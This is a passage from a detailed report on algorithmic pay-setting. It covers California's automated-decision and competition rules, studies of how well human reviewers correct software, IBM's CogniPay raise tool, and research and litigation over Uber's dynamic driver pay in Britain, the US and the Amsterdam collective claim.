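A different set of Californian rules applies much more directly to wage-setting, because it expressly counts decisions about compensation as significant decisions, including those about salaries, hourly pay, pay per assignment and bonuses. The California Privacy Protection Agency completed these regulations on automated decisions in 2025. They apply to larger businesses and to those that trade heavily in personal data. Businesses covered by the rules that already use automated decision technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027.

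The regulations apply to technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that the business uses the result without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must meet three conditions:

- know how to interpret and use the software's output
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

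A manager who knows how the raise table works, reads each employee's file and can enter 5 per cent instead of 4 would meet all three requirements. The manager who took nine seconds would fail the second. As in Europe, there is no minimum review time, so the employer would have to show by other means that the manager did the analysis.

An earlier draft of the regulations also covered software that was a key factor in a person's decision. That provision resembled the Schufa rule and would have covered many recommended raises, but the agency dropped it after businesses objected. A California employer can now keep its pay software outside the regulations by having a competent manager review each figure, even if the manager nearly always agrees.

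If nobody reviews the figures, workers are entitled to notice before the employer uses the software and to an explanation on request. They can also opt out, unless the employer uses the software solely to assign work or set compensation and it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A driver in California may therefore learn why the app offered $12.40 but has no right to have a person set the pay instead.

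### Employers who share a pay tool

Diligent review by a manager at each employer might be enough under data protection law, but it is not enough under competition law, because employers are supposed to compete for workers. Suppose five hospitals in one city give their confidential pay data to the same vendor, whose software then recommends that all five pay a new nurse 38 an hour. Even if each hospital has a manager who can change the figure, the five managers can still follow a common plan, just as five computers could.

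In their January 2025 guidelines on business practices that affect workers, the US competition authorities warned that sharing information through software that generates pay recommendations can be unlawful even if employers do not have to follow the recommendations strictly. The guidelines are not law, but the principle is old. In 1960 a federal appeals court ruled against Californian car dealers who had agreed on a list price, even though it was only a starting point and customers regularly bargained it down.

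Employers can face government action for sharing pay information even without an algorithm. In 2022 three American poultry companies agreed to pay $84.8 million to settle government allegations that they had shared information about plant workers' pay, partly through a consultant's surveys. Managers at each company still set the wages.

Final authority can still matter. In 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had bought the same pricing software. The guests who sued did not show that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data, and the hotels were free to ignore its advice. Buying the same tool was not in itself an unlawful agreement. The case concerned room rates, but an employer could make the same argument about salaries. The argument would be much stronger if the tool used only public data and the employer's own records.

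In Europe the closest precedent involves Lithuanian travel agencies that used a common booking system, Eturas. Its administrator sent them a message that online discounts would be capped at 3 per cent. Agencies could still give bigger discounts by taking extra technical steps. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have colluded, unless they publicly distanced themselves from it, reported it or produced other evidence, such as a record of regularly giving bigger discounts.

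That last kind of evidence applies well to pay software. A hospital that could have overridden the 38 but never did would be in a weaker position than one that had often paid nurses 40. Since 2026, California has also specifically banned the use of a common pricing algorithm as part of an unlawful agreement. The ban covers algorithms that only recommend prices, and it treats workers' compensation as a price.

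### What an employer would have to show

Nearly all these tests depend on records that only the employer can keep. An employer that wants to prove that a person made the decision should therefore save more than the approver's name.

| Rule | Test | Evidence that would help to show it was met |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as regulators read it | A person with authority and competence considers the relevant data and can change the result | Access rights in the pay system, the information on the manager's screen, time spent, reasons for keeping or changing figures |
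| Amsterdam Court of Appeal, 2023 | The review is more than symbolic | Reviewers' qualifications, notes of a conversation with the worker before the decision, cases in which the reviewer disagreed with the software |
| Schufa ruling | The person does not draw strongly on the software's score or recommendation | A figure that the manager wrote down before seeing the recommendation, raises that reflect facts outside the data |
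| UK law since 2026 | A person is meaningfully involved, taking account of profiling | The same records, and an account of what the manager added to the profile |
| California's privacy regulations | A person can interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has authority to change it | Training records, files the manager opened, a log of changes |
| California's SB 947 (discipline and dismissal only) | If the employer relies primarily on software, a person corroborates the result | Witness interviews, work samples or evaluations that support it, and a copy of the notice to the employee |
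| Competition law | Employers set pay independently of their rivals | Proof that the tool does not pool confidential data, and a history of pay that departs from its recommendations |

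## Whether human reviewers correct the software and can keep pace with it

A manager can pass all these tests and still approve the wrong raise. There is more research on how well people correct software in courts, hospitals and recruitment than in wage-setting, so part of the evidence here comes from those fields.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 laws, bills and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made by software alone. Others require that officials be free to reject the software's advice, and the strictest call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people usually cannot do what any of these policies require of them.

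Automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the software. When people reject its advice, they often do so in the wrong cases. American judges, for example, have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations can increase people's trust in a wrong recommendation. Spotting mistakes is also difficult because agencies usually adopt software that predicts better than the staff who must check it.

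Green also objects that a human reviewer makes a bad system look safe. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for precision but, when critics objected, called it only a "second opinion". After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief and the vendors blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. A vendor of pay software could likewise advertise its product as fairer than managers and then, after a bad raise, point out that a manager had approved it.

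Managers may also approve the software's figure to avoid blame. Albright compared judges' bail decisions with and without an algorithmic recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases, perhaps because judges expected less blame if a decision went wrong. A manager might find it safer to approve the 4 per cent raise the software recommends than to defend a raise of 5 per cent. If the manager then blames the software and the vendor blames the manager, the employee may find that nobody takes responsibility for the decision.

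Green's evidence comes mostly from government and includes an exception, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their software's errors. Managers may also do better, because they know more about their staff than judges know about defendants. But the objection about bad systems holds even if reviewers are excellent, as Dubal's criticism of individualised pay also implies.

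### Justifying the software before using it

Green would neither leave algorithms to run alone nor ban them all. Before using one for an important decision, a public agency would have to explain in writing why the use is appropriate. Some uses would be off limits. For the rest, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how trustworthy the software is. Applied to pay, the results might look like this:

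| | Little need for individual judgement | Great need for individual judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy software** | Mostly software: a yearly step on a pay scale | Mostly people, with software only if research shows that it helps: a merit raise |
| **Untrustworthy software** | Mostly people, on the same condition: deductions based on a faulty time clock | People only: a bonus for leadership |

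An agency that wanted people and software to work together would also need evidence that this improves decisions. Green suggests testing the combination in a laboratory, first with ordinary volunteers and then with the staff who will use it. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan before the agency adopted the software. Green models this requirement on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

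In a private company, the nearest equivalent to a city council is probably a works council with a veto. It would also be unreasonable to expect a bakery with nine employees to run laboratory tests. A vendor could run them once for all its customers, but each large employer would still have to monitor its own managers, because how people respond to software depends on local details.

### What people do with wrong advice

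In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had prepared the figures, so they knew which were wrong. Participants caught 82 per cent of errors such as mixed-up digits, and about 77 per cent of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Only 21 per cent accepted one correct figure that required specialist knowledge to verify.

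Managers would probably notice a salary of 26,400 instead of 62,400, but they would be much more likely to miss a midpoint taken from an unsuitable salary survey.

A small bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. Half the participants also had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. This extra work led them to reject fewer wrong figures but also fewer right ones, so accuracy hardly changed. If an employer requires a written reason for each override, reviewers might likewise do fewer favours for friends but also make fewer corrections.

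In a résumé-screening experiment by Wilson and colleagues, 528 people worked with simulated AI that preferred candidates of certain races. Participants followed even moderately biased recommendations up to 90 per cent of the time, according to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). *BiasLab* (2026) reports that people working without AI chose candidates from the different groups at equal rates, so the bias came from the software.

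Professionals resisted the AI's advice more in an experiment by the European Commission's research centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in HR or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between two applicants twelve times, and earned more if a chosen applicant had performed well. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI.

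The participants' independence did not protect the applicants. Participants favoured women when working without AI, but those using the generic AI favoured men. They followed it as often as others followed the fair one, even though the screen showed how gender had affected each grade and the researchers had warned them that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate. In later interviews and workshops, some participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. A manager told mainly to stay within budget may well put the company's interests first too.

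The evidence of automation bias is weaker for experts doing familiar work. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples and could revise their estimates after seeing an AI's advice. In 560 assessments, the advice moved their estimates across an important threshold only 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 made a correct judgement wrong, the latter in about 7 per cent of all assessments. Time pressure did not make correct judgements more likely to be changed to wrong ones, but it seemed to make the errors larger.

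*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found automation bias in fewer than one in ten answers from each group. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their real jobs. Many of the studies that found it used online workers with no stake in the result.

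The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. A manager who has to face the employee the next morning should therefore be less prone to it than an online volunteer, though someone who spends all day approving prices for couriers they will never meet may not be. This is an informed guess, because none of these experiments asked managers to review raises for their own staff.

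### Why people may still want a reviewer

People may consider a decision fairer when a person makes it, whether or not that person catches any mistakes. For *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues interviewed 21 people who rented out holiday homes, then showed 223 others a scenario about a city looking for illegal holiday rentals. Either AI alone decided whether to warn the owner, or a civil servant decided after considering the AI's output. The researchers also varied whether the AI used fixed rules or probabilities, and whether its data came from public records or cameras.

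Participants rated the decision-maker higher on ability, benevolence and integrity when the civil servant decided than when AI decided alone. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average benevolence score rose from −1.68 for AI alone to −0.49 with the civil servant, which was still negative. Neither the type of model nor the source of the data had a clear effect by itself. Participants who gave higher ratings for ability and integrity also tended to believe more strongly that the process was fair.

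Supporters of human review can take this as evidence that it makes decisions more acceptable. The finding also fits Green's worry about false security, because the study measured opinions and not whether the civil servant corrected anything. But not every kind of reviewer may reassure people. Yurrita and colleagues note that two earlier studies, in which a person only supervised the AI, found no significant difference in perceived fairness between this arrangement and full automation. An employer that adds a manager just to click "Approve" may therefore not improve its pay decisions or make its staff happier.

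### Who overrides well

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested whether judges improved on an algorithm's bail recommendations by overriding them. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. An employer could not safely assume that its managers belonged to the 10 per cent, but it could examine past overrides and give more freedom to managers whose changes had turned out well.

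Software can also be designed to make use of what reviewers know. In a hiring experiment, *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) found that participants correctly overrode the software for engineering candidates. The best results came from an algorithm designed to account for people's likely overrides, even though 376 of the 961 participants who received recommendations failed a question about how their algorithm worked.

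A few overrides can be enough to defeat the purpose for which a system was chosen. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that a policymaker who ignores how staff will change an algorithm's decisions can choose the wrong algorithm, even if staff are allowed to change only a small share of cases. Suppose an employer introduces a formula to give 300 men and 300 women the same average raise of 4 per cent, and lets managers change 5 per cent of the raises. If managers use all 30 changes to give men 6 per cent instead of 4, the men's average becomes 4.2 per cent, again higher than the women's.

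### IBM's managers and their recommended raises

The most direct evidence on raises comes from IBM, which built a tool called CogniPay to recommend a high raise, an average raise or none for each employee. According to SHRM, it considered the employee's performance, what other employers paid, demand for the employee's skills, and how often people with those skills resigned. In December 2019 Joanna Daly, the IBM vice president responsible for pay, told SHRM that "less than 5 percent of managers" had disagreed with the tool's recommendations.

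This figure counts managers rather than raises, and the share of raises changed may be smaller. Suppose 1,000 managers each have 12 employees, and 50 of the managers disagree with the software. If each of the 50 changes one raise, they change 50 of the 12,000 raises, or 0.4 per cent. If each changes all 12, they change 600, or 5 per cent. Either way, managers very rarely rejected the advice, perhaps partly because changing it took more effort than it was worth.

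IBM's *The business case for AI in HR* also reports that managers "tend to follow" the recommendations and says that this helped to prevent overpayment and underpayment, but agreement alone cannot show that it did. The tool could continue to learn from managers' decisions, which is useful if managers think about each raise. If they accept most recommendations out of habit, the tool would still count each acceptance as confirmation that it was right.

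IBM also says such tools can cut the preparation for a round of raises from thousands of hours to a few. Much of that work was no doubt tedious, but managers may have used some of the time to think about their staff. IBM's attrition figures show how many people stayed but don't measure whether their pay was fair.

The closest experiment to software that sets pay job by job is about prices. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), many participants adopted an algorithm but ignored much of its advice. Even for the recommended price they followed most readily, compliance was between 50 and 79 per cent. If everyone had followed the algorithm, the sellers would have colluded. The overrides hurt the sellers but helped the customers, so whether an override counts as a mistake can depend on whose interests matter. The same would be true if a hospital manager ignored a shared pay tool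 and offered nurses more.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

Whether review reduces errors depends on three shares. Let *e* be the share of pay figures that are wrong before review, *h* the share of wrong figures that reviewers fix, and *f* the share of sound figures that they spoil. The error rate after review is:

*e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f*

Suppose the software gets 5 per cent of wage figures wrong, and reviewers fix 30 per cent of those but spoil 3 per cent of the correct ones. Out of 10,000 figures, 500 start out wrong. Reviewers fix 150 of them, leaving 350, but spoil 285 of the 9,500 correct figures. Now 635 are wrong, so review has raised the error rate from 5 to 6.35 per cent.

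Review helps only if *e* is greater than *f ÷ (f + h)*, which is about 9.1 per cent for these reviewers. If the software got 20 per cent of figures wrong, they would reduce the error rate to 16.4 per cent. If it got only 1 per cent wrong, they would raise the rate to 3.67 per cent. A reviewer whose own performance stays the same can therefore start adding more errors than they remove as the software improves.

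The experiment by Beck and colleagues shows how much the initial error rate matters. Four of the seven figures used to score participants were wrong, so someone who accepted everything would have been right 43 per cent of the time. Participants were right about 67 per cent of the time, which is a large improvement, but few employers would buy pay software that was wrong more often than right.

Reviewers may also get worse when the software improves. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found that recruiters with lower-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance. The more experienced recruiters accounted for most of this effect. People who expect mistakes seem to stay alert. If reviewers of excellent pay software stop checking its output, *h* falls along with *e*.

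The formula treats all errors as equally bad. If each of the 150 figures that reviewers fixed had been wrong by 1,000, and each of the 285 they spoiled ended up wrong by only 100, they would remove 150,000 of error and add 28,500, a good result despite the higher error rate. The formula also assumes there is a right answer. The courier at the closed bridge was entitled to 5.20 under her contract, but two sensible managers can disagree about whether an employee deserves a raise of 4 or 5 per cent. For merit raises, the formula can count only clear mistakes, such as an outdated rating or a sales figure that belongs to somebody else.

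### A million jobs a day

If a platform prices one million jobs a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, the reviews take about 8,333 hours, or 1,042 eight-hour shifts, every day. Each review may take longer than that. Participants in the emissions experiment averaged 48 seconds to check one figure, even after some practice. At that speed, the platform would need 1,667 shifts a day.

Reviewers who cost 20 an hour would add about 0.17 to the cost of each job. If the software underpaid 5 per cent of jobs by 1.50 and reviewers fixed 30 per cent of those, workers would recover an average of about 0.02 per job, minus any losses from the reviewers' own mistakes. The platform could instead raise pay by 0.17 per job, which most workers would surely prefer.

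Human reviewers can keep pace with annual raises. A manager who spends 15 minutes on each of 12 staff needs three hours a year, and a manager with 40 staff needs ten. The employer has to set aside those hours before the deadline, and if it says it has no time, it is giving other work priority.

### Approval, samples, limits and audits

A platform that cannot check every price can check a random 1 per cent, which takes about 10 shifts a day instead of 1,042. Sampling is better at finding faults that affect many people than at getting one courier's money back, because any single wrong price has only a 1 per cent chance of reaching a reviewer. If the closed bridge made 400 deliveries wrong, there is a 98 per cent chance that the sample contains at least one of them. If reviewers recognise the error only 30 per cent of the time, the chance that anyone discovers it falls to about 70 per cent.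 Once someone has found the cause, the platform can correct all 400.

Limits on pay changes need hardly any staff. An employer can program payroll to hold any raise above 10 per cent, any cut, or any trip paid below the legal minimum until someone reviews it. This would catch most misplaced digits, but not a driver's loss of 0.70 a trip, however often it happened. It would also sometimes delay a deserved raise of 12 per cent.

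Limits can also direct reviewers to figures that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose warning signs flag 20,000 of the million jobs, and 40 per cent of the flagged figures are wrong. The same reviewers would fix 2,400 figures and spoil 360, in about 21 shifts. If they reviewed all million jobs, with 5 per cent wrong, they would fix 15,000 and spoil 28,500. The targeted check would still miss 42,000 wrong figures among the jobs that weren't flagged, so it needs to be combined with other checks.

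Auditors of the whole system look for patterns in the records of every job. They can compare what men and women earn for similar work, or give the pricing model the same trip twice and change only the driver's record of accepting low offers. If the price drops from 13.10 to 12.40, they have found an effect of that record that a reviewer looking at one price could never see. But auditors can't find facts that nobody recorded, such as a locked gate or a sick colleague's extra work. They also need access to the model and enough independence to ask awkward questions.

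| Check | Staff time for a million jobs | Errors it can find | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every figure | 1,042 shifts | Obvious slips, and facts that the reviewer happens to know | Faulty rules, and unequal pay across many workers |
| Random 1 per cent sample | About 10 shifts | Common faults and their causes | Rare faults and most individual errors |
| Limits on pay changes | Almost none, apart from checking the figures held back | Very large errors and pay below a minimum | Small errors, even if there are many |
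| Audit of the whole system | Depends on the analysis more than on the number of jobs | Unequal pay, bad objectives and gradual changes | Facts missing from the records |

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which presents the findings of Gaudeul and colleagues to policymakers, calls for a similar move from individual oversight to a wider system with continuous monitoring. The figures above strongly support this for platform pay. A sensible platform would apply limits every minute, review samples every day and run audits several times a year, while still letting workers complain about facts that the software did not have.

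For annual raises, an employer can have people approve every figure and also conduct audits. It could also ask managers to write down their own figure before they see the software's. Green cites evidence that making a preliminary decision can improve how people use an algorithm's advice. For example, a manager who wrote 5 per cent because the employee covered for a sick colleague has a reason to ask why the software recommends 4.

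### A trial with real raises

A large employer could measure how well managers review raises by randomly assigning the managers to three groups. In the first group, the software's raises would take effect without approval. In the second, managers would see the software's recommendations and could change them. In the third, managers would write down their own figures before seeing the recommendations and deciding. The employer should randomise managers rather than employees, because a manager with a fixed budget who gives one employee more has to give another less.

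A panel would check each raise against the employee's record, the pay rules and an interview with the employee, without knowing which group the raise came from. Researchers could also measure *h* directly by planting known errors, which they would correct before payday. They should record the size of each error, pay gaps between men and women with the same rating, complaints, resignations over the following year, and how much time managers spend.

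The trial would need about 4,600 pay raises in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase in the error rate from 5 to 6.35 per cent, by the usual statistical standard. Each group would therefore need nearly 400 managers with 12 staff each, and in practice more, because decisions by the same manager tend to be similar. IBM was introducing its tool to tens of thousands of managers, so a company of that size could run the trial in a single pay round. The employer should agree the design with workers' representatives beforehand and make up the shortfall for anyone the panel finds was underpaid.

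If the automatic raises had the fewest serious errors and no larger pay gaps, employers would have good evidence for dropping routine approval. If managers who wrote their own figures first did best, employers should keep approval but change the screen so that managers enter their own figures first. A platform would need a different trial, with random samples in some cities and targeted checks or audits in others, and the same number of staff hours in each. It could then compare how much underpayment each method found and how much of that money reached the workers.

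## What ride-hailing shows about pay decided by software

A platform can count underpayments only if it has a correct figure to compare each payment with, such as a rate in a contract. Uber's British drivers once had a fixed rate. Under dynamic pay, they can check that the app paid what it offered, but they have no fixed rate to compare the offer with.

Many of these drivers now earn less per hour than before. Having a person decide their pay again should help if it fell because no person was deciding it. But if the cause was what the company built its software to achieve, a person who approves the software's prices may change very little.

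### From a fixed commission to a price for each trip

Uber's original British system was easy to follow. The fare depended on distance and time, Uber kept 20 per cent (later 25), and the driver got the rest. At 25 per cent, the driver got £15 from a £20 fare, and a higher fare always meant more money for both Uber and the driver. People at Uber had chosen the rates, but software calculated each fare without a person approving it.

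Uber separated drivers' pay from passengers' fares in stages. Quartz's *Uber’s “upfront” pricing is helping it overcharge passengers* describes an early American version, in which passengers paid an estimated price while drivers still earned a rate per mile and minute. Uber kept the difference when the estimate was too high and bore the loss when it was too low. Later, Uber also fixed the driver's pay before the trip. It began doing so in Britain, the Netherlands and other European markets in 2020, according to *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, a page for drivers by Worker Info Exchange International, a non-profit that is now suing Uber.

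Finally, Uber let its share vary from trip to trip. Worker Info Exchange International dates this change to 2022 in Britain. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) dates dynamic pricing to February 2023 in London and says it had reached the rest of the country by that summer. The paper lists some of the inputs: the pickup and drop-off points, the time of day, week and year, and the chance that the driver or passenger will cancel. Uber has not disclosed the others.

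Drivers see their own pay before they accept a trip, but the app does not show them what the passenger pays, and Uber forbids them to ask. Around the start of 2025, Uber began showing British drivers its average share of fares for the week, but still not its share of each fare.

### What the Oxford study found

Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford used data protection law to get around this secrecy. Worker Info Exchange, a British partner in the research, acted on drivers' behalf to request their records from Uber. A reply typically contained 40 to 45 files, which the researchers had to clean and join. The resulting dataset covered more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024. Fifteen drivers also attended a session to discuss what the researchers should measure.

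| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour logged in, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour driving to a pickup or carrying a passenger | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25 per cent | 29 per cent |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25 per cent | 25 per cent |
| What Uber keeps per hour of driving, before its other costs | £8.47 | £11.70 |

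The two pay figures compare the year before February 2023 with the year after. They are adjusted for inflation but not for what drivers spend on fuel, insurance and repairs. The figures for Uber's share start from an earlier period, because the records for the year before the change lack usable fares. In the last row, that period is January 2020 to February 2022, which includes the pandemic. Some of the 38 per cent increase may also be inflation.

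Uber kept more money while its mean share stayed at 25 per cent because it took a larger percentage of expensive fares. Suppose Uber keeps 10 per cent of a £10 fare and 40 per cent of a £40 fare. The average percentage is 25, but Uber has kept £17 out of £50, or 34 per cent. Under the old commission it would have kept £12.50. Drivers can therefore be right to complain that they get less of the money even when Uber truthfully says that its average share is stable.

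Dividing one pay figure by the other gives a rough estimate of the share of logged-in time drivers spent on paid work, which fell from 60 to 53 per cent. If that share had stayed at 60 per cent, pay per logged-in hour would have been about £21.54 instead of £19.06. On this calculation, roughly four-fifths of the fall in hourly pay while logged in came from extra waiting and a fifth from lower pay for time spent driving. In most months since 2023, the drivers spent more time waiting for an offer than carrying passengers.

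Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. ETUC's *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025) says that 82 per cent of longer-serving UK drivers now earn less, which appears to be the same 93 out of 114. These drivers had volunteered through a campaign group, so the percentage may not hold for all of Uber's 100,000 or so British drivers.

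### Did pay become unpredictable?

Binns and colleagues trained statistical models on one year's trips and tested how well the models predicted pay for another year's trips. The models used more than 60 variables, such as distance, duration and time of day. A model scores 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than guessing the average every time. A very bad model can score far below 0.

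A model trained to predict drivers' pay from 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips. One trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on trips from 2023, the year dynamic pricing began. Binns and colleagues conclude that what drivers had learned about good times and places to work may no longer help them. But a model trained on 2023 trips scored 0.89 on 2024 trips, so pay had not become random, and drivers could perhaps learn the new pattern.

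Some of the study's other scores do not fit this conclusion. A model trained on trips from 2017 scored 0.79 on trips from 2023, and one trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 on 2024 trips. If old patterns had become useless, these models should have failed too. One field in Uber's records stopped showing the passenger's fare in February 2022 and showed it again a year later, so the −54 may partly reflect a change in the records. If the model used a field like that, the change could have ruined its predictions without any driver noticing a difference. The evidence on predictability is therefore weaker than the evidence on waiting and Uber's share, although many drivers said they could no longer anticipate their pay.

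### Why before and after is not enough

Binns and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two years cannot show how much of the loss the software caused. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers may all have changed in the same months, and drivers may have changed their habits in response to the new system.

The number of drivers matters most here because so much of the loss came from waiting. If the number of trips stays the same, a 13 per cent increase in drivers' logged-in hours is enough to reduce the paid share of those hours from 60 to 53 per cent, whatever the pricing formula. Drivers in the Oxford session blamed a recruitment drive, and one spoke of 10,000 new drivers on the road.

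This does not clear Uber, because it decides how many drivers to admit unless a regulator intervenes. It pays British drivers only from when they accept a trip, so an extra driver waiting for work costs it almost nothing and may shorten the passenger's wait. If recruitment did cause most of the fall in hourly pay, Uber's choices hurt drivers mainly through the number it admitted rather than through its pricing software.

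### Whether the price is personal

According to the Irish Examiner, Uber says it does not adjust the price of a trip for an individual driver's behaviour or use a driver's history of accepted and rejected trips to personalise offers. Critics point out that Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors the company was focusing on "the right trip at the right price to the right driver".

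The two statements could both be true. Uber could give every driver the same price for a given trip and still use their behaviour to choose who gets which trips. A driver who always got the bad trips would be worse off, even though the prices were not personalised.

Drivers have compared their offers side by side, and Consumer Reports ran a larger test in which volunteer passengers requested the same trips at the same time. Across 30 routes, the median gap between the highest and lowest groups of prices was 42.4 per cent. Uber replied that its pricing inputs are not personalised and change continuously in real time. Two people may still make their requests a few seconds apart, so even a large gap doesn't establish whether prices are personalised.

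The Oxford data are weak evidence in Uber's favour. Drivers whose pay held up tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered. If the software made lower offers to drivers who rarely refuse, those drivers would probably do worse. But drivers who accept more trips also spend less time waiting, which could hide the effect of lower offers.

Pay can also fall to the lowest acceptable level without any personal data, such as drivers' debts or habits. Suppose a platform offers a trip to the nearest driver at £11, raises it to £11.60 if that driver refuses, and keeps raising it until somebody accepts. It finds the cheapest willing driver nearby. Len Sherman of Columbia Business School, quoted by the San Francisco Public Press, says that Uber now has to pay only the minimum that any driver will accept. Britain's union federation, the TUC, likewise describes dynamic pay as continually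 testing what workers will accept.

Drivers also complain that the app offers less for the journey home after a long trip because it infers that they don't want to drive back empty. Software could do this with little more than the car's current location and the area where it usually works. Location is personal data, but a platform can hardly dispatch cars without it.

### The American figures

In the United States the argument is mostly about Uber's share. NELP (2025), a workers' rights organisation, reports that it rose from about 32 per cent when upfront pricing began to 42 per cent at the end of 2024, and that Uber stopped publishing its worldwide share in the first quarter of 2025.

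Sherman's latest study, from June 2026, puts Uber's take rate above 50 per cent in some cities this year. According to Business Insider's *Uber’s Take Rate Surpasses 50%, Affecting Driver Income* (2026), the study uses nine years of records from three drivers, one each in Dallas, Miami and Tampa, covering about 50,000 trips. About ten years ago, Uber took at most 20 per cent from these drivers, and their pay rose and fell with fares. Pay began to diverge from fares in 2019, when Uber cut driver payouts, and diverged much further in 2022, after upfront pricing arrived. Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation* adds that the drivers' take-home pay barely changed from year to year while fares rose sharply.

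The fifty thousand trips provide a lot of data, but about only three drivers. Each had driven in the same city for at least five years, so they may differ from the many drivers who leave sooner. The same pattern did appear in all three cities, which is somewhat reassuring.

Uber says it kept 21 per cent of the average fare in the third quarter of 2025, and denies that it became profitable by taking an ever larger share. Part of the disagreement is about whether to count the cost of the insurance Uber carries for American drivers, which Uber subtracts from its share. Suppose a passenger pays $30, the driver gets $15 and insurance costs $8. Uber's share is 50 per cent if it includes the insurance and 23 per cent if it does not. Either figure can be reported honestly, but the driver gets $15 in both cases. If insurance has become more expensive, that part of any increase in the higher figure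 is not due to a new pricing formula.

The American figures have the same timing problem as the British ones. Slee (2024) found in *Algorithmic "upfront" pricing* that average fares rose exactly when upfront pricing arrived, which strongly suggests a connection. Slee thinks Uber probably used the same method to cut drivers' pay, but higher fares are not direct evidence of a pay cut.

### The claim in Amsterdam

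On 2 September 2026, Worker Info Exchange International announced a collective claim against Uber at the Amsterdam District Court. The claim covers about 241,000 drivers in seven countries, which TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (2026) lists as the UK, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Germany, Poland and Romania.

The main allegation is that Uber's software sets pay and allocates work through automated decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR forbids. Earlier Amsterdam rulings may support this allegation because they treated the calculation of prices as an automated decision. Two further allegations are that Uber unlawfully trained its algorithms on drivers' data and that it sent the data to the United States without proper safeguards.

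Drivers want compensation for lost pay and distress, and an order to stop the unlawful conduct. WIE International's *Participation Agreement*, the contract that drivers sign, defines lost pay as the difference between what they received and what they would have received without dynamic pay. Oxera, a consultancy commissioned by the claimant, estimated that affected British drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021, or £3.44 an hour in real terms, and affected Dutch drivers €7,500 a year since 2022, or €7.15 an hour. The British hourly figure is close to the Oxford study's £3.14, but the two estimates may rely partly on the same drivers' records.

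Uber "categorically" rejects the allegations and denies that it personalises pay. It says that dynamic pricing lets it pay more for unattractive trips, that drivers see the price and destination before they decide whether to accept a trip, and that the percentage it takes has stayed relatively flat. It responded before it had seen the claim.

The court does not appear to have ruled on any part of the case by early December 2026, and a ruling may take a while. Chambers' *Collective Redress and Class Actions* (2025) reports that a Dutch court has asked the EU's Court of Justice whether an organisation can claim GDPR damages for people who have not given it a mandate. The Amsterdam court has paused a similar action against Google until it gets the answer. Worker Info Exchange International is asking drivers to sign mandates, which may avoid the problem for those who sign. A litigation funder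 pays the costs and can take up to 25 per cent of a driver's compensation if the claim succeeds.

The drivers may also struggle to prove that the lack of human authority over pay cost them money. The GDPR compensates people for damage that a breach caused. If the breach is that no person took part in setting pay, Uber can argue that a person following the same pricing policy would have set the same pay, so the breach cost drivers nothing. The drivers can answer that Article 22 bans the system as a whole, and that without the system Uber would have had to keep the old rates. The court would then have to decide what Uber would have done without the system, which might have included cutting the old rates.

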